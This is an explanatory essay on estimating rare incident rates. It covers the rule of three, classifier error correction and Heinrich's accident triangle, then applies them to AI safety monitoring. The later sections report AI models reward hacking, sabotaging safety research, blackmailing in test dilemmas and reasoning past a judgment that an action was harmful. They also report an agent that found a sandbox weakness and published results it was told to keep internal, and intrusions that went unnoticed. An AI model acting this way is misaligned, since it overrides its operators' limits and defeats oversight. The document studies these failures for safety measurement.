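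The bound also shows why a record with no incidents can be weaker evidence of safety than a record with some. A start-up with no incidents in 10,000 runs can rule out only rates above 300 per million. A larger company with one incident in 10 million runs has much better evidence of safety, because its interval is about 0.02 to 0.57 per million.

Drug companies use the rule of three for side effects that first appear after a medicine goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells them to base the frequency of these side effects on the rule and advises against using the rate at which doctors and patients report them. The result can be far too high, because a side effect that never appeared in a trial of 3,000 people gets a bound of 1 in 1,000 even if it affects one person in a million. The bound is the highest rate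 compatible with the data, not an estimate of the rate.

### Copies of the same model

Both the Poisson interval and the rule of three assume that one event does not make another more or less likely. For example, a worker slipping in Ohio does not affect a worker in Texas. Hallowell and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for injuries, though they admit that an accident in one hour may affect the risk in the next.

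The runs of an AI agent are much less independent, because every copy uses the same model weights. Copies in the same situation tend to either all make the same mistake or all avoid it, so failures come in clusters. For example, all six intrusions in Anthropic's 141,006 test runs happened under the same misconfiguration. A long series of safe runs therefore provides less information than the same number of independent runs would.

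Suppose the 10 million runs consist of 1,000 kinds of task, each repeated 10,000 times. In the extreme case, the agent either always fails at a given kind of task or never does. The developer has then effectively made only 1,000 observations, and the upper bound is 3 ÷ 1,000, or 3,000 per million. That is 10,000 times the bound for independent runs. In practice, users phrase their requests differently and the model's answers vary, so the right bound lies somewhere between 0.3 and 3,000 per million, depending on how similar the runs are. A developer would have to measure that similarity.

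A simple precaution is to apply the rule to larger units, such as customers instead of runs. If the runs came from 2,000 customers and none of them had an incident, the developer can say that fewer than 0.15% of similar customers would have one over the same period. This still assumes that customers are independent, but that is more plausible than assuming that two runs of the same task for the same customer are.

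Calculations of this kind don't cover situations that have not yet arisen. If the developer connects the agent to a payment system next month, its earlier runs will provide almost no evidence of how often it will send money to the wrong person.

### How detection errors distort a rate

The calculations so far assume that the developer notices every incident and never raises a false alarm. Real detection methods miss some incidents and flag some harmless conversations. Sensitivity is the share of incidents that a method finds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags.

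Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce roughly these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 10,090 | 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the classifier's flags are real incidents, despite its apparent accuracy. A developer that counted every flag as an incident would report a rate of 1,009 per million when the true rate is 10.

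The trend would be almost as misleading as the level. If harmful conversations doubled to 200, flags would rise from 10,090 to 10,180, or by less than 1%. The number of false alarms varies by about 100 from one period to the next through chance alone, which is more than the 90 flags from real cases. The developer would therefore see no clear change in the count if harmful conversations doubled or stopped entirely.

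### Correcting the measured rate

In 1978 the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published a formula that corrects a measured rate for both kinds of error:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the formula gives (0.001009 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), or about 0.00001, which is the correct rate of 1 in 100,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to AI systems that grade other AI systems' output, a method many developers now use to check conversations.

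The correction works only if the developer knows both error rates accurately. If the developer believed the false-alarm rate was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the formula would give 121 incidents per million, twelve times the true rate. If the developer believed it was 0.11%, the formula would give about minus 100 per million, which is impossible. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within about 1 in 100,000, people would have to check about 10 million harmless conversations, as many as the chatbot had.

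Medical researchers have the same difficulty with far more common conditions. In an example from Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. In a separate study of the test's accuracy, 1 of 32 uninfected people had tested positive. After correction for the test's errors, the estimated share with HIV was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no infections to a higher rate than the uncorrected one. The corrected figure would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive, and below zero if two had.

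The formula also fails if the detection method flags harmful and harmless cases equally often, because the denominator is then zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that the correction is unstable even when the two rates are only close. An analyst who gets an impossible result can at least see that something is wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studied AI systems that recommend products and films. Three of its four corrected rates for one film catalogue were negative because one of the error rates was estimated from only three human labels.

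The correction can also produce a plausible but wrong rate. Edwards and colleagues stress that error rates measured on one set of cases must also hold for the cases in the main study. A developer might measure its classifier's sensitivity on conversations that testers wrote to be harmful. If real users describe their problems less directly, the classifier will miss more harmful conversations, and the corrected rate will be too low.

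For rare harms, it is usually better to have people review the flags. In the example, reviewers who read all 10,090 would find the 90 real cases, so the estimate would no longer depend on the false-alarm rate. The developer could then divide 90 by the sensitivity of 0.9 to estimate that there were 100 real cases in total. It would still need to measure the sensitivity, which is difficult because reviewers reading randomly chosen unflagged conversations would find only about one missed case per million.

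Complaints can help estimate a classifier's sensitivity if users send them without knowing what it flagged. If users report 20 conversations that prove to be harmful and the classifier had flagged 12 of them, its sensitivity is roughly 60%. The true figure is probably lower, because users tend to report the obvious cases, which classifiers are also more likely to flag.

### Evidence of missed events

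*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of incidents at the company's AI services, compared with 13.7% at its other cloud services. The difference is partly because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service.

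Monitors caught the other 61.7% of the recorded incidents. Their sensitivity must have been lower than that, because incidents that neither people nor monitors reported are absent from the records. The monitors at the AI services also raised more false alarms: 11.0% of the incidents they reported were not real, compared with 3.8% at other services. (This percentage is a share of the alarms, so it is not the false-alarm rate in the formula. The chatbot's classifier had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, yet 99% of its alarms were false.)

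Most serious incidents at Microsoft involved slow service or failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, such as poor answers or a faulty content filter. Chen and colleagues note that users often had to report these bad-output incidents themselves.

Older industries miss many events too. Cooper cites estimates that British workers fail to report 57–80% of workplace incidents, in some cases probably because of pressure to keep the numbers down. At those rates, the reporting system has a sensitivity of 20–43%.

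A failure count can also be zero because it leaves out the results of a tool that detects failures. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check found no failures in 100 test conversations, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects. A later set of 220 conversations helped explain why. An AI grader had noted suspected bugs in 125 of them, and most of its notes concerned order confirmation, but the automated check never used the grader's results. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

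These were one company's test conversations, and many of the defects affected quality rather than causing harm. But the case shows that dividing a count by the check's sensitivity can't correct a count of zero, because the result is still zero however low the sensitivity is. In another batch, the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, which suggests a sensitivity of 22%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from 6% to 55%, so the true number of problems could be about 2 to 16 times the number caught.

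OpenAI has used users' reactions to look for failures that its tests did not anticipate. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI graders that search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was worsening, then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models in conversations with these signs. In one, ChatGPT wrote spreadsheet code that deleted whole rows, and the mistake was discovered only when the user complained about the lost data.

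This is a good way to find new kinds of failure, but it cannot produce an incident rate. It would tend to miss harm to people outside the conversation and harm that the user enjoys, as when a chatbot agrees with someone's delusions. Its results also depend on the grader. Sheahan found that newer models were better than older ones at detecting real problems, so a developer that upgrades its grader may record more incidents even if its chatbot has not changed. To compare incidents before and after the upgrade fairly, the developer would have to run the new grader on the old conversations.

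### OpenAI's internal zero

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that monitoring tens of millions of internal coding-agent runs had produced about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest severity. If there were 20 million independent runs and the monitoring caught every incident, the rule of three would put the rate of top-level incidents below 0.15 per million.

Neither condition is likely to hold. The runs all came from one company, whose staff probably gave similar work to a small number of models, so there were fewer independent observations than runs. Missed events weaken the bound further. If the monitoring catches only a share of top-level incidents, the bound becomes:

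upper bound = 3 ÷ (runs × sensitivity)

| Sensitivity to top-level incidents | Upper bound per million runs, if independent |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 15 |

The 1,000 moderate alerts show that the monitoring system could raise alerts, unlike the disconnected alarm at the coffee company. They do not show which row of the table applies, because a method that catches moderate incidents well can still be poor at catching severe ones. OpenAI has no real top-level cases on record, so it would have to estimate the sensitivity from staged ones, which may be easier to recognise.

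The zero is still strong evidence against frequent top-level incidents. If one run in 10,000 had caused such an incident, there would have been 2,000 of them, and even a method that caught 1% should have found about 20. But if there were only three, a method with a 50% chance of catching each one would miss all three about one time in eight.

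## Heinrich's ratio: whether minor accidents predict major ones

When serious accidents are too rare to count, a company can try to judge the risk from minor ones, which are common. Many safety managers have done this with a ratio from H. W. Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company, estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. The numbers usually appear as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

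Frank Bird and George Germain proposed a new version of the ratio in the 1960s, with 1 major injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 events without injury. They also argued that preventing minor accidents and near misses would reduce serious accidents in proportion. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) describes their triangle as the most widely recognised in use. A version from 2003 extends to 300,000 "at-risk behaviours" for each death, although its two lowest layers are estimates.

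The popular doctrine combines three premises:

- **Stable ratio:** the number of minor accidents for each major one is roughly constant.
- **Shared causes:** minor and major accidents happen for the same reasons.
- **Proportional reduction:** a company that has fewer minor accidents will therefore have fewer major ones, in the same proportion.

A book-length reappraisal of Heinrich, *Preventing Industrial Accidents* (Busch, 2021), likewise discusses fixed ratios, proportional reduction and prediction separately. The distinction matters because a stable ratio alone would not justify the doctrine. If a company doubles its workforce, its minor and major accidents may both double, leaving the ratio unchanged even if the two kinds of accident have nothing in common.

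### What Heinrich counted

Heinrich defined a "major injury" as any case reported to an insurer or to the state's compensation commissioner, and a minor injury as a scratch, bruise or cut that needed only first aid. He added that most major injuries were not deaths, fractures or dismemberments, and that some required no time off work. A major injury was therefore close to what American employers now call a recordable injury, so TRIR counts the injuries at the top of Heinrich's triangle. His ratio does not measure how common deaths are.

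Many people who cite the ratio miss that its top layer includes injuries with days away from work. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, mentions a safety director whose company had one death and 30 such injuries in a year, and who thought this confirmed Heinrich's figures. All 31 cases belong in the top layer, so to match the ratio the company would also have needed about 900 first-aid cases and 9,300 accidents without injury.

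It is also unclear which records Heinrich used for the ratio. The first three editions of the book mention only "a most interesting and absorbing study". The fourth, published 28 years after the first, gives the number of cases as "over 5,000". The 12,000 insurance claims and 63,000 records from plant owners described in the book belong to a separate study of what causes accidents. The original data are lost, so nobody can check. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition, told Manuele that he and his co-author had only the earlier editions to work from.

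Manuele doubts that the data ever existed in a usable form. By Heinrich's own ratio, about 4,500 of 5,000 cases would have been accidents in which nobody was hurt, and employers in the 1920s rarely opened a file on those. Heinrich also kept changing the description of the 330 accidents without explaining why or mentioning any new data:

| Edition | How Heinrich described the 330 accidents |
|---|---|
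| 1931 | They "all have the same cause" |
| 1941 | They are similar and "of the same kind" |
| 1950 and 1959 | They are of the same kind and involve the same person |

The last description is especially hard to believe, because few people can have had 330 accidents of one kind, and even fewer can have had them all recorded.

### Whether the ratio is stable

Later researchers who counted accidents for themselves got very different ratios. Rebbitt lists several, including figures for four British industries:

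| | Serious injuries | Lesser injuries | Events without injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | 1 | 29 | 300 |
| Bird and Germain, 1960s | 1 | 10 | 630 |
| Fletcher, 1972 | 1 | 19 | 175 |
| British food manufacturing | 1 | 5 | 48 |
| British oil production | 1 | 4 | 126 |
| British hospitals | 1 | 10 | 195 |
| British construction | 1 | 56 | 3,569 |

Some of the variation comes from definitions. The British rows, for instance, start from injuries that employers had to report by law. But all four British rows use the same definition, and the ratio of events without injury to serious injuries is still 74 times as high in construction as in food manufacturing.

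The ratio can also change quickly within one country. British surveys found 7 minor injuries for each major one in 1990, and 13 in 1995–96.

Different hazards are an obvious reason for ratios to vary, because some kill much more readily than others. American mines have to report accidents to a federal regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, give the share of deaths and injuries that each hazard caused from 2000 to 2012. Combining those shares with the total number of injuries in an earlier paper, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018), gives these approximate figures:

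| Hazard | Deaths | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Such injuries per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 223 | 10,000 | 45 |
| Roof falls | 68 | 3,400 | 50 |
| Machinery | 145 | 11,300 | 78 |
| Slips and falls | 76 | 24,600 | 325 |
| Handling materials | 10 at most | 33,600 | Over 3,000 |

A mine's overall ratio therefore depends on its mix of hazards. A mine that replaced its trucks with workers carrying sacks would have more injuries per death and might be a safer place to work.

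The ratio for a single hazard can also change when safety improves. If a builder gives every roofer a harness, just as many roofers may slip, but fewer will die, so the number of slips per death will rise.

Rebbitt concludes that no universal ratio exists but that a company can still learn from its own ratio. For example, if the number of near-miss reports per injury suddenly drops, staff may have stopped reporting near misses.

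### Whether minor and major accidents share causes

Heinrich wrote that the main causes of accidents without injury and of major injuries are, "in average cases, identical". Manuele calls this a myth and says that many serious injuries are unique events with several interacting causes, and that similar cases rarely appear in a company's earlier records. This argument rests partly on a review of more than 1,700 investigation reports, but Manuele says about 80% of them had inadequate information about causes. The reports are therefore a poor basis for deciding whether the causes differ.

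Whether minor and major accidents seem to have the same causes depends on how precisely people describe those causes. Manuele quotes a study of 91,773 injury cases in Pennsylvania in 1953, which found that unsafe acts contributed to 93% of non-fatal cases and 97% of fatal ones. Hazardous physical conditions contributed to 92% of non-fatal cases and 94% of fatal ones. With causes described this broadly, non-fatal and fatal accidents look almost identical, but only because nearly every accident involves both.

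The mining figures are more specific and look very different. Handling materials caused about a third of the injuries that led to lost or restricted workdays, but was not among the ten leading causes of death. Powered haulage caused 10% of those injuries but 29% of the deaths.

In Heinrich's defense, *Discussing Heinrich, Part 3* (2011), a blog review of an earlier book by Manuele, argues that the shared-cause idea applies only to similar accidents, and that Manuele instead refutes a claim about all accidents. Busch (2019), in *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, argues more broadly that recent critics attribute claims to Heinrich that a proper reading of his work does not support.

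The description of the 330 accidents changed between editions, but every edition restricts them to accidents with the same cause or of the same kind, which gives the defenders some support. The sentence about "average cases" has no such restriction, so Heinrich is partly responsible for the popular reading.

The claim that minor accidents predict major ones is much more plausible when it is restricted to one type of hazard. A worker who stumbles on a loose scaffold board and catches the rail has had nearly the same accident as one who stumbles and falls. Linda Bellamy, who studied accidents in the Netherlands, argued in 2015 that smaller accidents can help companies prevent major ones if they analyze each type of hazard separately.

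The restricted claim is also less convenient, because a manager cannot draw a conclusion about deaths from the total number of minor injuries alone and has to know which hazards the injuries came from.

### Whether fewer minor accidents mean fewer major ones

National statistics often show different trends for minor and serious accidents. Mehta (2018) reports in *Worker fatalities at 8-year high* that the American incident rate fell from 8.5 per 200,000 hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, but that 5,190 workers died in 2016, the most in eight years. The contrast is weaker than it looks because it compares a rate over 23 years with a count over eight, and deaths can rise simply because more people are working.

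Insurance claims allow a fairer comparison. Manuele cites inflation-adjusted figures for American workers' compensation claims in 1999 and 2003. Claims under $2,000 fell the most. The percentage reduction was about a third as large for claims between $10,000 and $50,000, and about a fifth as large for claims above $50,000. The cost of a claim is only a rough guide to the severity of the injury, but the figures are strong evidence that minor and severe injuries do not fall in proportion. They do not rule out a weaker link, since expensive claims fell too.

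Rebbitt also cites Mendeloff and Burns, who found that in construction, American states with low injury rates tended to have high death rates. This is probably because employers can easily leave a cut hand out of the records but can hardly hide a death, so a state where many injuries go unrecorded appears to have few injuries for its number of deaths. Other researchers whom Rebbitt cites also blame poor reporting for much of the gap between injury and death rates.

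The mining figures show why proportional reduction can fail even if every record is accurate. Halving the injuries from handling materials would have reduced injuries with lost or restricted days by 17%, but it would have prevented at most 5 of the 772 deaths, even if deaths from that hazard had also halved. Halving haulage accidents of every severity would have reduced those injuries by only 5%, but it would have prevented about 110 deaths. A company that chose between the two by injury rate would pick the one that prevents far fewer deaths.

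### The test in 27,446 mines

In one of the largest tests of whether minor accidents predict deaths at the same workplace, Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. They checked whether the number of minor accidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there the next year. They counted each year in which a mine had any deaths as one case, so that a single disaster could not dominate the results, and found 668 cases.

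The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio of 2 means that the odds double. For rare events, the probability roughly doubles too. The researchers calculated each ratio twice, the second time adjusting for hours worked and for the other three types of event:

| One more of these events in a year | Number recorded | Odds ratio for a death the next year | After adjustment |
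|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other injury needing more than first aid | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Before adjustment, every type of event predicts deaths. Much of the link comes from size, because mines with more workers have more accidents of every kind. After adjustment, the two most common injury types, which make up most of an ordinary injury rate, have almost no predictive value. This is consistent with Hallowell and colleagues' finding of no association between TRIR and deaths in their ten companies.

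Yorio and Moore warn that controlling for size can also overcorrect, hiding part of a real effect, because size affects both minor accidents and deaths. In the later paper, Moore and colleagues treat the two columns as upper and lower bounds.

Even the strongest predictor, a recent disabling injury, is little help in forecasting whether a particular mine will have a death. The study covered about 215,000 mine-years, and a death occurred in roughly 0.3% of them. For mines with a recent disabling injury, the odds are 6.63 times as high, which gives a probability of about 2%. A regulator could reasonably inspect these mines first, but about 98 in 100 of them would have no death the next year even without an inspection.

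The study found no fixed ratio either. Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 events without injury would raise the risk of a death as much as one permanently disabling injury. But odds ratios multiply, so the unadjusted figures give about 25 events (1.08²⁵ ≈ 6.8), and the adjusted figures give about 16.

The results looked more like a triangle when the researchers measured severity by a mine's total lost and restricted days in a year. After adjustment for hours worked, mines with 1 to 16 such days were no more likely to have a death the next year than mines with none. The odds of a death were 1.75 times as high for mines with 17 to 100 days, and 2.69 times as high for those with more than 100. The researchers chose these groups after trying several others on the same data, which makes a neat pattern more likely to appear by chance. Someone should repeat the test with the same groups in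 another industry.

Yorio and Moore conclude that mines that reduce minor accidents should expect fewer deaths, though by an unknown proportion. Their data show that minor accidents and deaths are correlated over time, but not that reducing minor accidents reduces deaths. For example, unstable rock could cause both near misses and deaths. A manager who discouraged people from reporting near misses would then lower the count without making the rock any safer.

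### Minor events that could have killed someone

Events in which nobody was hurt predicted deaths after adjustment, while most injuries did not. This may be because of what American mines have to report. Reportable events without injury include roof falls, explosions, fires that burn for more than 30 minutes and failures of hoisting equipment. About three-quarters of the recorded events were falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face, many of which could easily have killed someone standing underneath. Yorio and Moore speculate that these events have more in common with fatal accidents than ordinary injuries do.

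Under the most promising successor to Heinrich's triangle, a company counts only the injuries and near misses that could have killed or permanently disabled someone, instead of every minor accident. Safety specialists call these serious-injury precursors. A precursor is an event or condition that shares a causal path with a serious accident and can occur before it. Manuele rejects the triangle but accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones if a high-energy source is present, such as a moving vehicle or live electrical equipment. According to Mehta, the Campbell Institute, a workplace safety research group, has called for a redesign of the triangle.

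In the mining data, powered haulage, machinery, roof falls and falls from the working face together caused 62% of deaths but only 26% of injuries with lost or restricted days. A company that counted only injuries from these four hazards would exclude about three-quarters of the injuries and keep those most relevant to deaths. The selection would still be crude, because it would include a finger pinched in a conveyor guard but leave out a fall from a high ladder.

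Smaller counts are also more subject to chance, so a plant that counts only 5 of its 20 recordable injuries a year will find it harder to see a trend. Adding near misses helps only if people report them for every important hazard. The mining data included about 240 reported roof falls without injury for each death from a roof fall. For powered haulage, it included only about 95 reports of incidents without injury and 223 deaths, so the triangle was upside down. Trucks presumably narrowly missed people far more often than that, but the law did not require mines to report near misses of this kind.

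Another difficulty is deciding which events could have killed someone. Two assessors may disagree about a dropped hammer that landed a metre from a worker. They are less likely to disagree if the criterion is measurable, like the oil industry's thresholds for releases. Assessors can calculate a falling object's energy from its mass and the distance it fell. A 1-kilogram hammer has about 294 joules after falling 30 metres and about 10 joules after falling 1 metre. A company can set a threshold in joules for all dropped objects, and similar thresholds for vehicle speeds and voltages.

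Companies should also have two people classify the same sample of events separately, and they should be careful about how they report the result. If each assessor marks 20% of events as potentially fatal completely at random, the two will still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), mostly on events that neither marked. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

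If assessors would agree on 68% of events by chance, then agreeing on 84% would give a kappa of (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. At that level, a change in the number of precursors from one year to the next might only mean that someone else had classified the events.

Heinrich's idea holds in a narrower form, in which a small event is evidence about a large one only if the two share a causal path. To apply this rule, an investigator has to describe how the small event could have become the large one and what stopped it. At Texas City, the earlier releases of flammable material from the stack would have led to an explosion if the cloud had been large enough and reached a source of ignition. A worker tripping over a hose could not plausibly lead to an overfilled tower, so the number of trips is not evidence about that risk.

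## Whether minor AI misbehaviour predicts serious harm

Some writers on AI safety apply Heinrich's triangle to AI. They put the few deaths linked to AI at the top, hundreds of minor accidents in the middle and thousands of near misses at the bottom. The exact numbers matter little to them, but they argue that if minor accidents and near misses increase, deaths probably will too, and that developers who deal with minor failures will have fewer serious ones.

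The argument that minor AI misbehaviour predicts serious harm depends on the same three premises as Heinrich's doctrine: minor and serious incidents share causes, the ratio between them is stable, and reducing minor incidents reduces serious ones proportionally. Shared causes are more plausible for AI than they were for factories, but a stable ratio is less plausible.

### Evidence for a shared cause

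Copies of an AI model share their weights and tend to make the same mistakes, so we can learn something about millions of runs from a single minor event. But that event doesn't show that the model will also do something much worse, since a model could mishandle files and never break into a hospital's network.

Research on reward hacking links minor misbehaviour to serious harm more directly. Developers train models on coding tasks by running automatic tests on the code and rewarding the model when the tests pass. A model reward hacks when it gets the reward without doing the task, for example by making the program exit before the tests can run.

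*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers told a model about several ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its instructions or through extra training documents. They then trained it on tasks that Anthropic had used to train its real products, choosing ones where these methods would work. The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

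The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training on chats. Afterwards it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who counted only bad replies in chats would have missed the remaining misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. They then averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. They compared several ways of training the model:

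| Training | Did the model learn to cheat? | Misbehaviour elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with loopholes | Yes | Rose |
| The same tasks, with an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable | Yes | About the same as in models that never cheated |
| The same tasks, after training on 56,000 documents that presented cheating as acceptable | Yes | Rose the most |
| Tasks with the loopholes closed | No | Did not rise |

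The scores in the first and third rows did not overlap. The five runs in the first row scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and the four in the third scored between 0.37 and 0.55. If the documents had made no difference, the third row would have had a 1 in 126 chance of containing all four of the highest scores.

The table supports the shared-cause premise, but how often the models cheated would not have been enough to distinguish those in the first two rows. Both groups cheated, but only the models in the first row became worse elsewhere. Interviewing the models would not have helped much either. Those in the third row described cheating favourably and defended that view when challenged, as the documents had taught them to, and they still turned out the worst.

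The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the intrusions of summer 2026. Anthropic partly blamed two faults, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and said its earlier reports on its models had already described both. IST gives an example of motivated reasoning in which Claude, while preparing to publish malicious software, reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be an attack and "not okay", then decided that the environment was staged and went ahead.

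Anthropic had seen signs of both tendencies before it disclosed the serious events. This is weaker evidence that minor misbehaviour predicts serious harm than it sounds, because developers' reports describe many bad tendencies, and anyone who searches them after an incident will usually find one that fits. A fair test would be to list the tendencies in advance and check how many led to serious events.

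### Evidence that behaviour stays in its context

Other attempts to reproduce the reward-hacking result have been inconsistent. In some, models learned to cheat habitually on coding tasks but otherwise hardly changed. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which presents a small test environment for studying cheating, argues that an otherwise well-behaved model can learn to cheat simply because the reward is imperfect and the training is strong enough. This is a reason not to infer too much about a model from cheating alone.

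Even when misbehaviour spreads, it spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on narrow sets of bad examples gave bad answers to some unrelated questions much more than to others. The models' internal activity on a question before this training helped predict how badly they would answer it afterwards. Developers might eventually use such measurements to find out which minor misbehaviours go with which serious ones, instead of assuming that they all go together.

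Good behaviour learned in one setting can also fail to carry over to similar ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The model took the unethical option 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

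The rate fell from 22% to 1%, but training of this kind did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that used other situations. Similarly, after training on artificial dilemmas, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

Training worked better on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. It matched the best result on the test dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better in the wider audit. The conversations were not much like the test, so the improvement more likely reflects a general change in the model.

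Another developer had less success instilling general habits. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment in training models on documents that portrayed AI as either well or badly behaved. Documents about badly behaved AI made a model behave worse in tests that resembled the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests, neither kind of document made a substantial difference.

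These results count most against proportional reduction. A minor misbehaviour may be a symptom of a general fault, and training may remove the symptom without fixing the fault. The developer would then have fewer minor incidents but the same risk of serious ones, and would be less likely to notice the fault. A fall in minor incidents is therefore convincing evidence of a lower risk of serious ones only if the model also improves in situations that the developer did not train on.

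### Why old ratios expire

The ratio of failed attempts to serious incidents stays stable only if the chance that an attempt succeeds stays the same. A factory worker's chance of falling off a ladder does not rise tenfold from one year to the next, but AI models can quickly become much better at getting past restrictions.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which an agent worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to improve the training of a small language model. The agent was told to post results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the challenge's own rules, which said to submit them to a public GitHub page. Its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from outside systems, blocked the submission. The agent spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one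 and published its result. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it and built on it.

Earlier models had met the same obstacle. According to OpenAI, they were less persistent, found no weakness and gave up on that part of the task. (IST mentions this in its account of the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI was writing about the NanoGPT case.)

Persistence alone can change the odds dramatically. If each try at escaping has a probability p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

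chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, an agent that gives up after one try escapes 1% of the time, while one that makes 100 tries escapes 63% of the time. The escape rate can rise this much without the agent becoming more skilled or more inclined to break rules.

Here is how a safety team could go wrong, with invented figures for two models that each complete a million runs:

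| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to get past a restriction | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share of those runs that succeed | 0.1% | 10% |
| Successful escapes | 1 | 50 |
| Failures per success | 999 | 9 |

The team expects one escape per 1,000 attempts, based on the older model. Attempts fall by half with the newer model, so the team predicts one escape every two million runs, but the model escapes 100 times in that many runs. The team counted the attempts correctly, but the ratio it had calculated from the older model no longer held.

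IST asks whether the cluster of intrusions at two leading developers means that their models have crossed a common capability threshold. If they have, ratios from before the threshold are of little use for either company. There are too few intrusions to settle the question, and all of them also depended on conditions unrelated to capability: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents live, and there was some route to the internet.

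### Whether anyone recorded the failed attempts

The earlier models' failures would have been valuable warnings, but OpenAI does not say whether its staff recorded them as near misses. A useful log would have to distinguish a model that stops at a restriction and tells the user from one that searches for a way around it and finds none. The second case is a near miss, because only the model's lack of skill or persistence prevented an escape. If both are logged as "task incomplete", nobody reading the log can tell that the restriction is about to fail.

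Other organisations have not counted failed attempts either. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, and its collection includes 18 of the most interesting. It thinks there were probably also attempts that failed, but does not say how many.

Successful intrusions can go unnoticed too. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth intrusion, which happened in January, about three months before the earliest one in its July report. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the missing records only in August, while gathering material for an outside review. If Anthropic had calculated a ratio or trend in July, it would have left out the January case.

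The records may also become harder to interpret. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigators often rely on written reasoning to tell a deliberate attempt from an accident, so the number of recorded attempts could fall just because the evidence of intent had disappeared.

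### Forecasting from the tail

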